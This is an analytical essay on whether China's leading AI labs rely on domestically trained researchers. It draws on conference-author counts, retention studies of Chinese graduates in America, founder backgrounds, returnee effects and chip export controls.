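OODA Loop's *DeepSeek AI's Talent Strategy Signals a Shift in Global Innovation Leadership* takes the DeepSeek finding further, citing the Hoover count as evidence that China is building "a self-sufficient AI talent pipeline". Zegart and Johnston had come close to this claim when they wrote that China can develop world-class researchers "without relying on Western expertise". They changed this to "largely without" in their policy brief a month later.

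Brookings extends the finding to the whole country, claiming that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. Its evidence is two companies, DeepSeek and the start-up Manus, and later in the same commentary it describes their founders and core technical teams as only "largely" Chinese-trained. Brookings concludes that importing talent is a "short-term workaround" and that America should change how it treats academic achievement. It proposes that the country stop sorting young children into maths tracks, challenge the wider dislike of academic competition, and give science and maths contests as much prestige as athletic championships. These may be good ideas, but they don't depend much on where DeepSeek's staff studied.

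### Chinese graduates at NeurIPS

The Economist has the best evidence that DeepSeek is part of a wider change. Its journalists randomly sampled 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and traced the education of almost 4,000 authors. They followed a method that MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, used for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), an article published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives more of the earlier results.

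| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | 51% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| All authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| All authors at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |

These are big changes for a six-year period. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* had treated an earlier MacroPolo analysis of the same conference as evidence of a Chinese brain drain.

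The Economist describes the 68% as people who remained in China, but the figure probably includes some who left and came back. Its earlier figure of "roughly a third" appears to be Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 37% of the Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample were at Chinese institutions, which counts people only by where they were at the time. A better measure of independence is the share who went on to graduate study in China, which The Economist puts at about three-fifths in 2025. That is close to Hoover's China-only share for DeepSeek, so the company's staff look fairly typical of Chinese AI researchers.

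The Economist acknowledges that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies publish more than the leading American labs, which have become secretive. A Chinese researcher who joins one of those American labs may stop publishing at NeurIPS, which makes the share in China look higher than it is. This could explain some of the rise since 2019, but it is unlikely to explain most of a doubling. Most NeurIPS authors also don't build frontier models, so the sample is better evidence of the supply of possible recruits than of who works at the labs.

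### Who stays in America

Zegart and Johnston judge retention by the DeepSeek authors with American affiliations, nearly 70% of whom now work in China. But even if 900 of every 1,000 Chinese researchers with American doctorates stayed in America, a company in Hangzhou would hire its American-trained staff almost entirely from the other 100, so nearly all of those staff would be in China.

Counting an American company's staff in the same way gives the opposite answer. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15%, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Presumably nearly all of them work in America, which would make America's retention of Chinese-trained researchers look almost perfect.

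Measuring retention requires choosing a group of people first and then seeing where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the 100 researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. With only 100 people in the group, the true share who stay is plausibly between about 79% and 92%, but even the low end is far from Zegart and Johnston's description of researchers "passing through".

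Returning seems to have become more common. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This group includes people who studied outside America and leaves out those at American labs that rarely publish, so it doesn't contradict Carnegie's figure. More of Carnegie's 100 may also return later. *China AI Atlas*, an online guide to Chinese labs from the technology newsletter Tech Buzz China, includes an analysis of 10,969 Chinese-affiliated researchers, which found that those who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorate.

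Zegart and Johnston could reply that a few departures matter a lot if the right people leave. The careers of Carnegie's ten support this. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly worries about the tacit knowledge that moves with a researcher, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking.

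Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about the people who never come to the United States. They acknowledge that their data on this are limited, but later figures from The Economist support their concern. Uncertain visas and suspicion of Chinese scientists are among the reasons to stay away. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. Lee thinks the loss from the shrinking pipeline "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

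Chinese graduates are still going to America, however. Those at American institutions made up about 15% of the 2019 sample (100 of 675), and The Economist's figures imply about 11% in 2025. But NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, several times as many as in 2019. The number of Chinese graduates publishing from America has therefore almost certainly grown, though the number publishing from China has grown much faster.

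If most foreign students who come to the United States still stay, the country would gain more by admitting more of them than by trying to raise an already high retention rate. Sheehan and Zhuang want research grants and predictable visas for foreign students, along with investment in American high schools. Zegart and Johnston recommend much the same policies, so the dispute over retention affects the order of priorities more than the choice of policies.

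### Other Chinese labs

DeepSeek's leadership is less typical than its staff. According to *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026), Liang is rare among the founders of top Chinese labs in having no known period at a Western lab. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, is one of Carnegie's ten returnees. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Nikkei Asia also reports that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego, where Chinese companies hoped to recruit graduates of American universities.

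These labs compete closely with DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire judged that V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model in April, but only narrowly, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performing comparably on most public tests. Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which set a size record with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot, whose founder trained in America, and DeepSeek, whose founder did not, have reached about the same level. This makes it hard to argue either that Chinese AI needs returnees or that it could have come this far without any.

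Nobody seems to have published an author count for Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance or Qwen (Alibaba's model team) like the one Hoover did for DeepSeek. The closest substitute is Tech Buzz China's list of researchers at ten active labs and two that are no longer competing. About 63% of them have what it calls a "China-school signal", meaning a link to a Chinese school, so the figure seems to include people who later studied abroad, as Yang did. It isn't clear how many of the other 37% studied abroad and how many have no recorded education. The editors chose the researchers by hand and looked for leaders, so the figure isn't comparable with Hoover's.

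The larger conference sample in the Atlas gives mixed evidence of self-sufficiency. Of the researchers with Chinese doctorates, 79% are now in China, so about a fifth have left. Only 596 of the 1,480 people in the 2025 cohort (40%) have a Chinese doctorate on record. Tech Buzz China describes "a largely self-sustaining domestic system", which seems too strong for a cohort in which most people have a foreign doctorate or no recorded one. It also says the "domestic pipeline" has grown 7.9 times since 2015, but in its own Atlas that figure is the growth of the whole cohort, wherever its members studied.

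The evidence that ordinary staff at other labs resemble DeepSeek's is better. An American researcher visited Moonshot, Zhipu, Qwen, Xiaomi, Meituan and others in 2026, and reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large proportion of the core contributors at every lab were still students. He contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer internships. This is an impression from visits, and he doesn't say where the students were enrolled, but most were presumably at Chinese universities. Tech Buzz China also reports that some former DeepSeek staff now lead work at ByteDance and Xiaomi.

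It seems likely that most of the people building models at China's leading labs studied mainly in China, while several of the people in charge trained or worked in America. Counting where Moonshot's or Qwen's paper authors studied and worked could show whether this is right.

### Training, research and chips from abroad

"Self-sufficient" can mean that Chinese universities supply enough good researchers, or that Chinese AI would carry on much as before if foreign help stopped. A count of researchers' careers is evidence only about the supply of researchers, and that evidence is incomplete because the count misses some foreign training.

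The clearest example is Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing lab where Daya Guo and some of the DeepSeek team's teachers trained or worked. Tech Buzz China finds that more leaders of Chinese model-building have spent time there than at any other Western lab. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* claims that, until the last few years, the Chinese AI papers that mattered generally came from this lab. This is probably too sweeping, but the lab did produce ResNet, a 2016 paper on a design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train.

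Chinese researchers make up most of the lab's staff, and the people it trained would still be teaching and running teams in China if Microsoft closed it. The lab may also be losing its appeal. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia of a rumour that Microsoft's Beijing researchers can't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, and said that if it were true, it would make more sense to go straight to a Chinese company. The Stanford Review itself notes that a team from a Chinese university and ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2024.

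Returnees also teach people who never went abroad. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a 2026 working paper on elite Chinese scientists. When local scientists worked with a returnee, the quality of their research, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and about 15% three years later. Each additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain in research quality of about 17% even among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. Institutions that attract returnees may have been improving anyway, and the paper isn't specifically about AI. Still, some researchers with entirely Chinese careers have probably learned a good deal from colleagues who trained in America.

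Chinese labs draw on foreign ideas and models as well. Zegart said on the Hoover Institution podcast that DeepSeek had essentially replicated the performance of OpenAI's best model without access to its methods, knowing only that such a model was possible. American labs accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that distillation can't fully explain the Chinese labs' progress, because they have also published real innovations that American researchers recognise (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Learning from published research doesn't make China unusual, since Zegart noted that Americans were already studying DeepSeek's model.

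Dependence on American chips is more serious. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek acknowledged when it released V4 in April 2026 that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers. DeepSeek had designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but American officials say the company trained it on smuggled ones from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Chinese chips are gaining share in China's AI chip market. They held 41% of it in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023.

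Experts disagree about what export controls achieve in the long run. McGuire credits them with helping to give America a lead of about seven months and thinks tighter controls could extend it to years. Chan agrees that they have slowed Chinese labs for now, but expects them to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. On either view, the controls can hold back a lab even if all its researchers trained in China. Zegart and Johnston are right that controls won't reduce the number of Chinese researchers, but that doesn't show that talent is the more urgent problem for Washington. The Chinese labs in Interconnects' account had plenty of able people but badly wanted more Nvidia chips.
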